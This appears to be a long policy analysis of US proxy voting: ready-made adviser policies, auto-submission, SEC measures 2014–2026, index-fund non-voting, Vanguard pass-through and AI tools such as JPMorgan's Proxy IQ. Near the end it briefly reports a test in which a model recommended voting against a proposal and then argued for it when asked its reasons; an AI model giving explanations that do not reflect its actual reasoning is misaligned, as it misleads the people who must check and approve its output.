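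Glass Lewis reported that its ready-made Public Pension policy opposed 18.5% of directors, compared with 2.1% under its benchmark policy, and supported 82% of shareholder proposals, compared with 50.8%. A fund that picks this policy has chosen a general approach to voting, but it has not decided whether a particular director deserves to lose, and in most cases nobody at the fund will consider that question later.

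A policy can also stay on the menu after it is no longer needed. The MacBride policy, one of the five in the data, dealt with fair employment at companies operating in Northern Ireland. Glass Lewis dropped it shortly before the 2022 season because shareholders had made no proposals on the subject for years.

Ready-made policies may become more important because large fund managers now offer them to investors in their funds who want a say in the voting. The low rate of manual voting in these data may not apply to those investors, but they have even less reason to study individual ballots.

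### Whether banning auto-submission would help

The simplest way to make people handle every ballot would be to prohibit auto-submission, which the SEC has considered. In their 2024 draft, Hu and colleagues describe the SEC's concern that funds combining custom policies with auto-submission could deliberate less about individual cases. In a later version, they argue that a ban could backfire because teams that had to review every ballot would have less time for the important ones, and funds might give up their custom policies and rely more on the benchmark.

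How much time a ban would take depends on how closely people reviewed the extra ballots. The average institution in the data held shares in 464 companies, and the platform handled about 70% of institutions' ballots, so a ban would add roughly 320 meetings a year. If someone spent a minute on each, only pressing "submit", the work would take a little over five hours. That would hardly reduce research on contentious votes, but it would add no scrutiny. If someone spent half an hour on each, the work would take one person 160 hours, or four weeks, much of it in spring. That person would probably find some bad recommendations, but a team that could not hire anyone would have to cut back on other work. The harm that Hu and colleagues fear would therefore arise mainly if the ban led people to review the extra ballots.

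Whether the trade would be worthwhile depends on how much research a ban could displace. Funds with tailored policies seem to concentrate their attention on contentious meetings, and a ban could well leave them too little for each one. Funds without a custom policy voted manually about as often at contentious meetings as at others, so there is less sign of careful targeting that a ban could disrupt. Funds with ready-made policies submitted so few ballots themselves that they have little research to lose.

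The warning about custom policies is more speculative. If regulators banned auto-submission but allowed pre-populated ballots, a client could still open a ballot pre-filled with its custom recommendations and submit it. If regulators also banned pre-population, custom policies would become much less convenient. Funds with ready-made policies would have the most reason to give them up, because they rely on the platform for about 96% of their ballots. Some funds might instead stop voting on small holdings, if they were confident that regulators would accept it.

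No such ban was in force during the period, so the records cannot show how funds would react to one, and Hu and colleagues say that judging its overall effect would need a separate analysis. Their data suggest a rule that would take less staff time, though they do not test it. Special meetings were only 7.5% of the total, or about 35 a year for an institution with 464 holdings. Turning off auto-submission for those meetings alone, and allowing half an hour for each, would add less than 18 hours of work a year, or fewer for a team that already handles some of them. A person would then handle most merger votes, where a mistake can be expensive, but the rule would do nothing about a bad director whom both advisers support at an ordinary annual meeting.

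## Rules and voting programmes meant to reduce automatic following, 2014–2026

The SEC has never required a person to handle any class of ballot, even those on mergers. Between 2014 and 2020 it tried to change what fund managers thought the law expected of them and what they knew before they voted. It withdrew some of these measures in 2022. More recently, US officials have encouraged index fund managers to vote less, or to let their investors choose a voting policy.

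### Reminders and a withdrawal

The SEC's staff made the first attempt on June 30, 2014, in Staff Legal Bulletin No. 20, a set of questions and answers. The staff reminded fund managers that they remained responsible for their votes after hiring a proxy adviser and had to keep monitoring the adviser's accuracy and conflicts of interest. Akin Gump's *SEC Guidance on Proxy Voting for Investment Advisers and Proxy Advisory Firms*, a law firm's note to clients, predicted that managers might now feel less compelled to rely solely on proxy advisers, or might abstain from voting. The note also describes the staff's 2004 letters as "requiring advisers to vote on all matters", which neither letter did, so the staff were partly correcting a belief that even specialist lawyers held.

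A staff bulletin has no legal force, and this one left the 2004 letters in place, so a compliance department could still cite them if anyone questioned its reliance on ISS. There is little sign that the bulletin reduced automatic following of ISS. Shu estimates that ISS's influence over its customers' votes on directors grew between 2012 and 2017, though it might have grown faster without the bulletin.

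In September 2018, SEC staff withdrew both letters, two months before the agency's roundtable on proxy voting. The withdrawal imposed no new duty and left in place both the 2003 rule and the SEC's suggestion that a manager with a conflict could follow independent advice. Fund managers lost the reassurance the letters had given them and received no guidance to replace it until August 2019.

### What the SEC asked for in 2019

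The commissioners then issued their own guidance by a vote of three to two, according to MFDF's *SEC Issues Guidance on Proxy Voting* (2019), a note for mutual fund directors. In 2004 the staff had written that independent advice could "cleanse the vote" of a conflict. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) narrows that reassurance considerably. The commissioners wrote that such advice may reduce the conflict, but that the manager must still vote in the client's best interest, disclose the conflict and obtain informed consent.

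They also described what a manager should do before any vote, whether or not it has a conflict. It should investigate enough to avoid relying on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". For a manager that uses a proxy adviser, the SEC suggested several ways to check the votes before they go out:

- It could periodically sample the pre-populated ballots on the voting platform.
- It could have a procedure for considering new information, such as a company's reply to the adviser.
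- It could analyse a matter more closely if its policy does not cover it or if it is highly contested, as with a takeover or a rival slate of directors.

The SEC also wanted managers to consider whether one voting policy suits all their clients, since a fund seeking growth and one seeking dividends may have different interests in some proposals. Before hiring an adviser, a manager should look at the adviser's staffing, technology, methods and sources, and how it deals with companies that dispute its facts. The manager must review its voting procedures every year and document the review.

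The SEC phrased most of this guidance as things a manager "should consider" or "could" do, and added that its examples were not the only ways to comply. The guidance also allows automatic voting if the client agrees to it. For instance, a manager and client may agree that the manager will vote as the company's management recommends on every proposal unless the client objects or the manager decides that a different vote would serve the client better.

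Sampling is the most concrete of the suggestions, and simple arithmetic shows what it can do. For a random sample,

catch rate = (share of recommendations sampled) × (share of bad ones the reviewer recognises)

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and the reviewer recognises three-quarters of the bad ones she reads. If she samples 50 recommendations at random, she will read 2.5 bad ones on average and reject about 1.9, just under 4% of all the bad ones. Sampling is therefore almost worthless as a filter, but it is much better as an audit of the adviser, because she has about an 85% chance of finding at least one bad recommendation and can then look further. If she found nothing wrong in the 50, she could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the recommendations contained a fault she would recognise.

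She would do far better to sample where mistakes are likely. In the same example, alerts flagged 100 recommendations, including 40 of the bad ones. If she drew her 50 from that group, she would read 20 bad ones on average and reject 15, a catch rate of 30% for the same number of ballots. The SEC's suggestion to concentrate on mergers and similar matters applied to the annual compliance review, which looks at votes the manager has already cast.

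Closer analysis of contested matters could have changed practice the most. Between 2011 and 2017, the Glass Lewis platform automatically sent more than half of the ballots for special meetings, even for funds with custom policies. The voting records end two years before the guidance, and nobody has published later ones.

### The ban on auto-submission that the SEC rejected

In November 2019 the SEC proposed a rule for proxy advisers and raised the possibility of making them switch off some of their software. It decided against this, and explained why in the final rule adopted the following July (SEC, 2020). Under one version, an adviser would have had to suspend auto-submission whenever a company replied, or announced that it would reply, to the adviser's recommendation. Under another, the adviser would have had to stop filling in the ballot, temporarily or permanently. The Business Roundtable,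 which represents chief executives, and the National Association of Manufacturers supported limits of this kind. ISS, the Council of Institutional Investors and the New York City Comptroller were among the opponents.

The SEC accepted that clients would be more likely to read a company's reply if their ballots did not go out automatically. But it worried about time pressure close to the meeting and the extra staff clients might need, and decided to wait and see how practice developed.

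This was narrower than a general ban, and it favoured management, because a company replies when an adviser opposes its management but has no reason to dispute a recommendation in management's favour, however bad. Suppose that of the 50 bad recommendations in the example, 20 wrongly oppose management and 30 wrongly support it, and that companies reply to all of the first group. Even if every client studied every reply and rejected every mistake, clients would catch only 40% of the bad recommendations, and all the corrections would favour management. The proposal would have been a good remedy for companies that thought an adviser had treated them unfairly, which helps explain who supported it.

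### The 2020 rule and its supplement

The rule that the SEC did adopt relied on the same replies but placed no requirements on the software. US law regulates anyone who "solicits" shareholders' votes, and the SEC took the view that proxy advice generally counts as soliciting. To avoid the full burden of those regulations, advisers had to disclose their conflicts of interest to clients. They also had to adopt policies to ensure that a company received the advice no later than the clients did, and that clients could learn about the company's written reply before the meeting.

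An earlier draft would have required advisers to let companies review their advice before clients saw it. The SEC dropped the requirement after investors objected that it would threaten the advisers' independence. Companies therefore got no head start on a response. Placenti's survey suggested that many investors vote with ISS before a company has had time to reply, and a late reply can change those votes only if someone reopens the ballot.

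Experience in 2011 also gave some reason to doubt that companies' replies would matter even if clients received them. Companies publicly protested ISS's analysis of their pay plans that year, with no visible effect. Clients may not have seen the protests, which the rule would have fixed, or they may have seen them and been unmoved.

The SEC exempted advice based on clients' custom policies from the conditions about replies. According to Rose's Manhattan Institute report, the SEC reasoned that benchmark reports already contain most of the underlying research. This is true of the facts about a company, but less so of how a client's own policy applies to those facts.

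On the same day, the SEC issued a supplement for fund managers on pre-populated ballots and auto-submission. According to the SEC (2020), a manager who learns that a company has replied to a recommendation "would likely need to consider such information" before voting, if the reply comes early enough and could reasonably be expected to affect the vote. The SEC also advised managers to consider telling clients how much they use auto-submission and what happens to an automatic vote when a company replies. Because an adviser whose platform holds pre-populated ballots knows how its clients are about to vote, the SEC said managers should check whether their contracts allowed the adviser to share that information.

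The supplement's duty applied only once a manager knew about a reply, which on its own would have given managers a reason to avoid finding out. The rule for advisers was supposed to prevent this by bringing replies to managers' attention, so each measure depended on the other.

### Reversal and litigation

The supplement and the conditions about replies were hardly ever in effect together. Advisers had until December 1, 2021, to meet the conditions, but in June 2021 the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcing them. In July 2022 the commissioners, by then under a new chairman, rescinded both the conditions and the supplement. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, the SEC had concluded that the conditions' benefits did not justify their costs. JD Supra reports that the SEC considered the 2019 guidance sufficient without the supplement. The SEC (2022) still maintained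 that proxy advice is generally subject to liability under the proxy rules, and Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the requirement to disclose conflicts of interest also survived.

On September 29, 2022, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the SEC had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies change their rules, when it decided not to enforce the 2020 conditions, according to another JD Supra article. In June 2024, the federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the SEC's 2022 rescission of the conditions because the agency had not adequately explained why it changed its position. Three months later, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the same rescission.

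In July 2025, the appeals court in Washington ruled in a case brought by ISS that a firm paid to give voting advice does not "solicit" votes as the statute uses the word. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 2020 conditions, which applied only to firms that solicit votes.

After six years, only the 2019 guidance remained in place for fund managers. A manager that redesigned its procedures in 2020 to handle company replies would have been following a supplement that lasted two years and relying on a rule that nobody enforced.

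### Whether robo-voting fell

No study isolates the effect of any of these measures. Two counts of robo-voters in the relevant years seem to conflict. Rose found that robo-voting declined slightly between 2019 and 2020, while Matsusaka and Shu found that it stayed roughly level from 2013 to 2021.

| Measure | First spring season it could affect |
|---|---|
| 2014 staff bulletin | 2015 |
| Withdrawal of the 2004 letters | 2019 |
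| 2019 guidance | 2020 |
| 2020 supplement on automated voting | 2021 |
| 2020 conditions about company replies | 2022, if the SEC had enforced them |

Rose's comparison can therefore reflect only the 2019 guidance and early action by managers who expected the 2020 rule. The number of robo-voting institutions fell by 5.8% to 114, which implies about 121 the year before, and their assets fell by 3.6%. But 33 of the 114 were new, so about 40 others must have stopped robo-voting. If each of these 73 institutions had been equally likely to start or stop, a gap of seven or more would occur by chance nearly half the time. Rose writes that the "modest trend" may or may not continue.

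Investors' policy changes are no more encouraging for the SEC. Rose counts 24 investors that rewrote their policies in 2020 to vote independently of their adviser. But at least three-quarters of the 33 new robo-voters had changed theirs to match ISS's guidelines. RMB Capital published a new policy in June 2020, and its agreement with ISS rose from 99.4% to 99.9%. Counsel Portfolio Services revised its guidelines a month after the SEC adopted its rule, in a year when its agreement rose from 99% to 99.6%. Fisher Investments' agreement fell from 99.8% to 97.3% after it rewrote its policies to comply with European regulations.

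Both studies' results are consistent with a small decline in 2020, or with none. If the number of robo-voting fund families had also fallen by 5.8%, a share of 33% would have become 31%, which most people would call stable. The studies also covered different kinds of investor.

Their counts make a large effect unlikely, at least for the 2014 bulletin, the 2018 withdrawal and the 2019 guidance. Other changes could have hidden a small effect. Index funds grew and voting platforms improved throughout the period, which may have increased robo-voting and offset any reduction from the SEC's actions. Fund managers also had the pandemic to deal with in spring 2020.

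A manager could also have done what the SEC suggested and still have counted as a robo-voter. The reviewer who sampled 50 of 1,000 recommendations rejected about two, so her firm would agree with its adviser 99.8% of the time, well above the 99% cutoff. Agreement rates can show whether managers stopped following their advisers, but the SEC had asked managers only to check the recommendations.

The SEC's guidance applies to the fund managers the agency regulates but not to state pension boards such as Wisconsin's, which vote on many of the same proposals. Comparing how the two groups' voting changed after 2019 would be a better test. Rose's proposal would help even more. It would require managers to report how often their votes match their adviser's recommendations and what percentage of the recommendations they reviewed internally. No SEC measure in this period required either figure. The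 percentage reviewed would at least separate managers who looked at the recommendations from those who did not, though it would not be a catch rate, since a quick glance might count as a review.

### Changing the advice

In 2025 the political effort shifted from fund managers to the advice itself. Texas passed Senate Bill 2337, which requires a proxy adviser to announce when its recommendation about a Texas company is based on non-financial considerations, such as environmental or social goals, and to give notice when it advises clients differently on the same proposal. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and in August 2025, days before the law was to take effect, a federal judge barred Texas from enforcing it against them while the case continued.

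On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14366, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. It directed regulators to review their rules and guidance on proxy advisers and consider revising or rescinding them. Daly of the SEC called the order a "seismic shift", according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

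A warning label could make a fund manager reconsider a recommendation, but only if someone opens the ballot before the platform submits it. Labels about non-financial motives would also not address ordinary mistakes, such as counting a board seat that a director has already given up.

Glass Lewis's decision to stop basing its recommendations on a single house policy from 2027 could change more. It will offer clients several perspectives instead, so a client that never chose a policy will have to choose one. ISS has no such plan, and ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that it would keep giving its advice to investors who want it, so a fund manager can still buy a single standard recommendation.

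Most clients already have a custom policy, but many of those policies are the benchmark with a few edits, so they too will need a new starting point after the change. Some clients may think about their voting policy for the first time in years.

The change should also reduce the risk, seen in the model with 35 shareholders, that all of Glass Lewis's clients make the same mistake. Clients who pick different perspectives will sometimes vote differently, so a mistaken judgement on a matter such as executive pay would affect fewer of them. But if every perspective draws on the same data, a factual error, such as recording our director as having six seats, would still affect them all.

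The effect at the ballot stage is harder to predict. Funds with ready-made policies rarely submitted ballots themselves, but they were too few and too unusual to show that choosing a policy from a menu makes people stop looking at ballots. A benchmark is also useful to clients who don't follow it, because Glass Lewis's objections to management seem to prompt people to look at the ballot. Without a benchmark, there will be no single Glass Lewis objection to prompt them. The firm could instead alert clients whenever its perspectives disagree. That might be a better signal, because it would identify the votes on which the client's choice of policy matters.

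### Permission not to vote

At the start of December 2026 the SEC turned to a different question, which was whether managers of index funds needed to vote at all. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* concerns clients with "passive" strategies, a term that covers index funds and also funds that pick shares by formula. A manager and such a client can agree that the manager will never vote, even on a merger, or that it will only ever vote "abstain". Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes three further arrangements:

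- Under mirror voting, the manager casts the fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders.
- Under pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or pick a policy, and the fund's votes reflect those choices in proportion.
- Under a hybrid arrangement, the manager votes only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections.

The SEC had already told managers in 2003 and 2019 that they did not have to cast every vote, and its staff said the same in 2014. The new guidance is more explicit and has political support. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule" and that it was time to break with it.

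All these arrangements require full disclosure and the client's informed consent, but an index fund manager's client is the fund, not the people who invest in it. The fund's board decides how much voting authority to give the manager. The SEC accepts that consent can sometimes be implicit, but if a contract gives the manager broad discretion and does not mention voting, the SEC presumes that the manager has authority to vote. A manager that wants to stop voting must therefore arrange this with the client.

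The options affect the result differently. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and index funds own 25 million of them. Other shareholders cast 36 million votes for a proposal and 24 million against, and nobody votes the remaining 15 million.

| What the index funds do | For | Against | Abstain | Shares represented | For, as a share of votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not vote | 36m | 24m | 0 | 60m | 60% |
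| Abstain | 36m | 24m | 25m | 85m | 60% |
| Mirror the others | 51m | 34m | 0 | 85m | 60% |

If the proposal needs only more votes for than against, it passes in every case. If it needs a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, it fails when the index funds abstain, because 36 million is 42% of 85 million. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs a majority of all the company's shares, so here it would pass only with mirror voting. An index fund that tries to stay out of a merger by abstaining or not voting is therefore in effect voting against it.

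A company meeting also cannot do business unless a minimum number of shares is represented. The SEC cites *Mirror Voting*, a September 2026 working paper by Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, which estimates that about 3% of meetings would fall short of that minimum if index funds did not take part. Abstaining or mirroring would avoid the shortfall.

### The arguments over voting less

Supporters of voting less argue first that voting costs money. Index funds are sold as a cheap way to match the market, and EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Atkins wants managers to consider whether proxy research and voting belong in such a product. Daly had said in January 2026 that "[n]ot voting makes sense in many situations". The earlier arithmetic on the value of research supports this view for most small holdings. Voting less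 would also give managers fewer chances to favour companies whose pension plans they run.

Some evidence suggests that removing the pressure to vote reduces automatic following. In Iliev and Lowry's study, small managers that felt free not to vote mostly skipped votes on executive pay or backed management, whereas mutual funds tend to follow ISS. Those managers differ from mutual funds in many other ways, but there is even less evidence for the other measures described here.

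Atkins has also said that the aim is for votes to fit clients' objectives and managers' duties, not to increase or reduce the number of votes. The guidance nevertheless leans towards fewer votes, since managers deciding whether to accept voting authority for a passive client are told to consider whether voting might be inconsistent with that client's objectives.

The first objection is that a policy intended to curb proxy advisers could make one of them more powerful. If index funds withdraw, everyone else's votes count for more, including those of the company's executives and of investors who follow a proxy adviser. In the example above, suppose that an ISS objection moves 15 million of the other shareholders' 60 million votes, while the index funds do their own research. ISS then moves 15 million of 85 million votes, or about 18%. If the index funds stop voting or mirror the others, it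 moves 25% of the result.

If the index funds had been following ISS themselves, their withdrawal would instead cut ISS's influence from 47% of the vote (40 million of 85 million votes) to 25%. Either case could arise, because index managers are more likely than others to follow ISS blindly, except for the largest, which have their own research teams.

Those teams are also at stake. They leave many companies unexamined, but Iliev and colleagues found that executives seem to behave differently when investors pay attention. If BlackRock or Vanguard stopped voting, some scrutiny would disappear, and others would have little reason to replace it. People also disagree about on whose behalf an index manager should vote. A commentary on FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Questions Voting by Advisers Managing Index Funds* suggests that the answer may not be clear for a truly passive fund.

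Not voting looks like an improvement for a small firm that automatically submits whatever ISS recommends. The firm wasn't scrutinizing its votes anyway, and abstaining removes a vote that only repeated ISS's opinion. The argument is much weaker for a firm that employs people to examine ballots. The SEC's guidance sorts managers by how they pick shares, but the relevant difference is whether they do any research on votes.

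### Choosing a policy at Vanguard

In pass-through voting, a fund still votes its shares but lets its investors decide how. According to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Vanguard runs the largest programme for individual investors, Investor Choice, in which each investor picks a policy for casting their share of the fund's votes.

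Almazora reports that the programme grew from 82,000 participants with $9 billion at the end of July 2025 to 507,000 with $151.3 billion a year later. But Vanguard (2026) offers the choice on about $4 trillion of assets, so participants hold less than 4% of the eligible assets. They are probably an even smaller share of eligible investors, since Vanguard had expected about 20 million to be eligible. In a survey that Ipsos conducted for Vanguard, 85% of investors said managers should consider their preferences when voting, but Vanguard's own policy remains the default for nearly all of the eligible assets.

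In the 2026 figures, which are weighted by assets, 38% of those who did choose picked the policy that follows the company's board. Another 28% picked the funds' own policy, which they would have had anyway, and 1% picked mirror voting. Most of the rest picked other ready-made policies. Retirement plans also take part, and one large plan can outweigh thousands of individuals in these figures. In 2024 Vanguard reported 43% for its own policy, 30.3% for the board's recommendations, 24.4% for an environmental and social policy and 2.3% for not voting. Those percentages may count investors instead of dollars, so the higher share for boards in 2026 is not reliable evidence that opinion has moved towards them.

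The choices seem to express real preferences. Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, reports that younger investors chose the environmental and social policy about twice as often as older ones, and that women chose it more often than men. In the model where a proposal is worth X + βY to an investor, β is the weight that investor gives to a particular cause. The programme gives Vanguard information about β, which it previously had to guess or ignore.

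It collects no information on whether a given proposal is good for the company. Investors have little financial reason to find out. Someone with $100,000 spread evenly across 500 companies has $200 in each, so even if their vote were certain to decide a proposal worth 1% of the company's value, voting correctly would gain them $2.

The board-aligned policy goes further by supporting whatever the board recommends, so by design it never catches a bad proposal from management. Matsusaka and Shu counted fund families that voted this way as robo-voters. Vanguard investors have now chosen this policy for about $57 billion of their investments. They may have good reasons, such as trusting directors more than fund managers, and they made a deliberate choice, unlike a firm that has forgotten its auto-submission setting. But their votes now follow a fixed rule instead of the decisions of a manager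 that employs analysts.

Under the board-aligned policy, the director with six board seats gets the vote regardless of the number of seats. ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice* describes another option that follows Glass Lewis's environmental and social recommendations, so the result depends on Glass Lewis's rule and data. Mirror voting copies the other shareholders, including any who relied on the wrong seat count. Only the funds' own policy leaves room for someone at Vanguard to notice that the director gave up a seat in April, and investors with 72% of the participating money have chosen other options.

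## JPMorgan's replacement of proxy advisers with an AI system

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business told clients in a memo that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and rely on its own AI system, Proxy IQ (Reuters, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, January 7, 2026). The bank had political reasons to leave ISS and Glass Lewis, which its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had accused of "undue influence". The change also tests whether a fund manager examines recommendations more closely when its own software produces them.

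### What Proxy IQ does

Proxy IQ gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to Banking Dive. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system also manages the voting and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments. A spokesperson said the bank would complete the switch by the end of March. Banking Dive's account does not name the model behind the system or list the documents the system reads.

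The bank had earlier planned to remove the advisers' recommendations from its internal voting systems by the end of 2024 and to receive their research reports without recommendations. If it kept to that plan, its staff spent 2025 reading outside research without recommendations, and Proxy IQ then gave them ready-made recommendations again. But the plan may have been delayed, because the January memo lists recommendations among the things the bank "no longer" needs from third parties.

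JPMorgan has few people to do the work by hand. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) lists 31 specialists in voting and in talking to companies worldwide, seven more than a year earlier. The US meetings alone average about 97 per specialist, not far below the roughly 120 that each ISS researcher covered in 2024. The bank's staff also held more than 1,300 discussions with companies in 2025, about four-fifths of them outside the US.

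### Who decides the vote

Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026), a committee of senior staff approves the voting rules every year. Some rules prescribe a vote that stands unless someone at the bank seeks an override, so disagreeing with a rule takes more work than following it. Suppose a rule required a vote against any director with more than five board seats. The bank would vote against our director with six seats unless an employee argued for an exception. The regional official in charge of voting would then review the argument, refer it to the committee if necessary, and keep a record.

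Other matters, including executive pay, mergers and contested board elections, require case-by-case decisions. The same official decides whether to send such a vote to the portfolio managers or to settle it based on the bank's experience with similar votes. So the rules don't guarantee that a portfolio manager will see any particular ballot, even on a merger. Portfolio managers who get involved may vote their clients' shares differently from one another.

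Outside firms still transmit all the bank's votes and decide some of them, such as those for certain index funds and some where the bank has a conflict of interest. In the memo, the bank claimed to be the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in its US voting process, but that claim describes only the votes it decides itself.

It is unclear how Proxy IQ fits into this procedure. The guidelines' description of the voting process mentions neither AI nor Proxy IQ. It commits the bank to reviewing the accuracy, methods and research quality of outside voting services but describes no equivalent review of the bank's own system, though the bank may well have one. Neither an error rate for Proxy IQ nor a count of the recommendations that people rejected appears to be public. The votes that JPMorgan's mutual funds cast in spring 2026 should be on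 public file, but working out how often anyone overruled the system would also require its recommendations.

### Wells Fargo and smaller firms

Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division made a similar break in the same month, but accounts differ on how complete it was. The pensions magazine IPE reported that it had ended its relationship with ISS and would use an internal voting system. Rourke Reed (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal's report in *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan*, wrote that Wells Fargo would rely more on its own analysis and less on standard recommendations, but that advisers might still supply research and logistics. If they do, Wells Fargo's staff could still compare their conclusions with an outsider's, which JPMorgan's staff no longer do for US companies. Neither account mentions AI in Wells Fargo's new process.

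Few firms could build a system like JPMorgan's, but others can use the AI research platform that Tumelo, a voting technology company, launched in January 2026. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati expect many small and midsize institutions that want help from AI to ask ordinary chatbots. Staying with a proxy adviser doesn't avoid AI either. Glass Lewis says in *The Fiduciary Test for AI in Proxy Voting* that it uses language models alongside software that follows fixed rules.

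### Daly's conditions

Brian Daly of the SEC endorsed the idea the day after the news about JPMorgan. He imagined an AI agent that would read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against the manager's stated values and produce recommendations "pretty much, for free". His conditions were that managers train such agents and review their output, and that the use of AI be transparent, auditable and consistent with the manager's duties to clients. He thought AI should enhance human judgement, not replace it. In *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*, Asaro, Altman and colleagues advise managers to include voting in their annual compliance reviews and to ensure that controls, human oversight and documentation cover any AI tools they use.

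Daly did not explain how much review would be enough. Someone who glances at each recommendation and presses "submit" has arguably reviewed the output. Earlier in the speech, Daly said of proxy advisers' recommendations that "we all know how much effort it takes" to override a default setting. That remark applies equally to a default from an AI agent.

The point about cost is stronger. In the earlier example of a $2 million holding, research that improved the decision by ten percentage points was worth $2, or two minutes of a compliance professional's time. If a model could analyse the ballot for ten cents, an improvement of half a percentage point would cover the cost. AI could make it worthwhile to analyse thousands of small holdings that nobody studies now. But a person's time costs as much as before, so the fund manager can still justify spending only two minutes checking the model's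 work, and less if the model is usually right.

### Language models on past ballots

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested how Llama 3.3, a language model Meta released in December 2024, would have voted on 5,185 shareholder proposals at US companies from 2009 to 2021. They gave the model each proposal, the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and told it to answer "For" or "Against" without explanation. Its answers matched ISS's recommendations 71.7% of the time. They also ran a version that included ISS's published guideline for the 4,566 proposals covered by one, and those answers matched 75.0% of the time.

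A program that always answered "For" would have matched ISS more often than the model did. ISS supported 74.1% of all the proposals, and the model matched it on 71.7%. ISS mostly opposed the 619 proposals without a guideline, so it supported at least 77% of the rest, where the model matched it on 75.0%.

The model was weak at objecting to proposals. Without the guideline, it opposed only 280 of the roughly 1,340 that ISS opposed. If ISS was right about all of those, the model caught 21% of them. It agreed with management even less, opposing about 13% of the proposals while management opposed 98%.

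ISS was not always right, however. In several years it opposed proposals that its own guidelines supported without exception. Proposals that the model supported also won more votes than others with the same ISS recommendation, including from funds that often reject ISS's advice. An earlier version of the study put the difference at 2% to 6%, according to The Deal. So the model seems to have detected something that mattered to shareholders and that ISS's recommendation missed.

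Lee and Souther also found that ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal the model supported when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. This could mean that companies had influenced ISS, though Lee and Souther caution that it does not prove this. A fund manager could use a model this way to audit its adviser, even if it never let the model vote.

Lee and Souther switched off the randomness in the model's output, so repeating the test gives the same answers. The wording of the instructions still affected how often the model matched ISS. Telling the model that it was a fund manager, instead of an analyst at a proxy adviser, lowered the match from 75.0% to 72.2%, so at least 130 recommendations must have changed. Telling it to apply only the guideline raised the match to 76.4%. The choice of model had a larger effect. Qwen3, a newer model from Alibaba, matched ISS on 31.7%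 of proposals without the guidelines and 66.3% with them.

Today's models are far more capable than either and might follow a guideline more closely. But part of the difficulty lies in the guidelines, because a fund manager that gives a model a vague policy leaves the judgement to the model. Llama matched ISS least often where the guideline called for a case-by-case decision, and the share of such guidelines grew from about 15% early in the period to about 45% by 2021.

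Chatbots that search the web are less consistent. Estin and colleagues, who work for a communications advisory firm, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity about contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. The chatbots favoured management 37% of the time on average, compared with 56% for ISS and 55% for Glass Lewis. In 38% of the contests, at least one chatbot changed its vote when asked the same question at another time or place, a change that a fund manager would miss if it asked only once.

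Well over half of the chatbots' answers also gave ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendation as a deciding factor. A small fund manager that replaced its adviser with a chatbot could therefore still be following the adviser's recommendation, but without having its report to read. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, which gives both sides in a contest an easy way to try to influence the answer.

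None of these comparisons establishes whether the votes were good for shareholders. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) approached that question in *The AI Proxy Advisor* with a different kind of AI, a statistical model trained to predict how a company's share price would react if a proposal passed or failed. In close votes, share prices did about one percentage point better over three days when the result matched the model's recommendation. Results that matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendations showed no comparable benefit. A three-day price change is a narrow measure of a good decision and leaves out whatever else a client cares about, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice.

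### What changes for the person approving the vote

| | Typical fund manager with a proxy adviser | JPMorgan's own decisions on US votes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The adviser, or the client through a custom policy | A committee at the bank |
| Who sees the reasoning | Clients and, for ISS's benchmark report, the company | Bank staff, though how much Proxy IQ explains is unclear |
| Is there a second recommendation? | Often, from the benchmark or another adviser | None from an outside adviser's own policy |
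| What happens if nobody acts | The platform sends the pre-populated ballot, if auto-submission is on | A prescribed vote stands, but whether it can go out untouched is unclear |

Most of ISS's and Glass Lewis's clients already have custom voting policies, so JPMorgan is not very unusual in writing its own. The change is that JPMorgan now applies its policy to each company in-house. Jane Sadowsky, a company director, argued in Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) that AI shifts judgement into the design of the model, the weight given to each factor and the rules for overriding the model, where outsiders can see less of that judgement.

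Proxy IQ might miss the news that our director gave up a board seat in April. ISS might make the same mistake, but the director's company could spot it in the benchmark report before the vote. JPMorgan's published process has no such step. However, a mistake in Proxy IQ affects only JPMorgan's votes, not those of every ISS client. That advantage would shrink if many fund managers built their systems on the same few language models, as Estin and colleagues expect.

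Explanations help an approver only if they reflect how the system reached its recommendation. In a small test described by Oxford Law Blogs (2023), a specially trained model recommended voting against a proposal, then produced an argument for the proposal when prompted for its reasons. Models have improved greatly since, but an approver still can't tell from a fluent explanation alone whether its facts are right.

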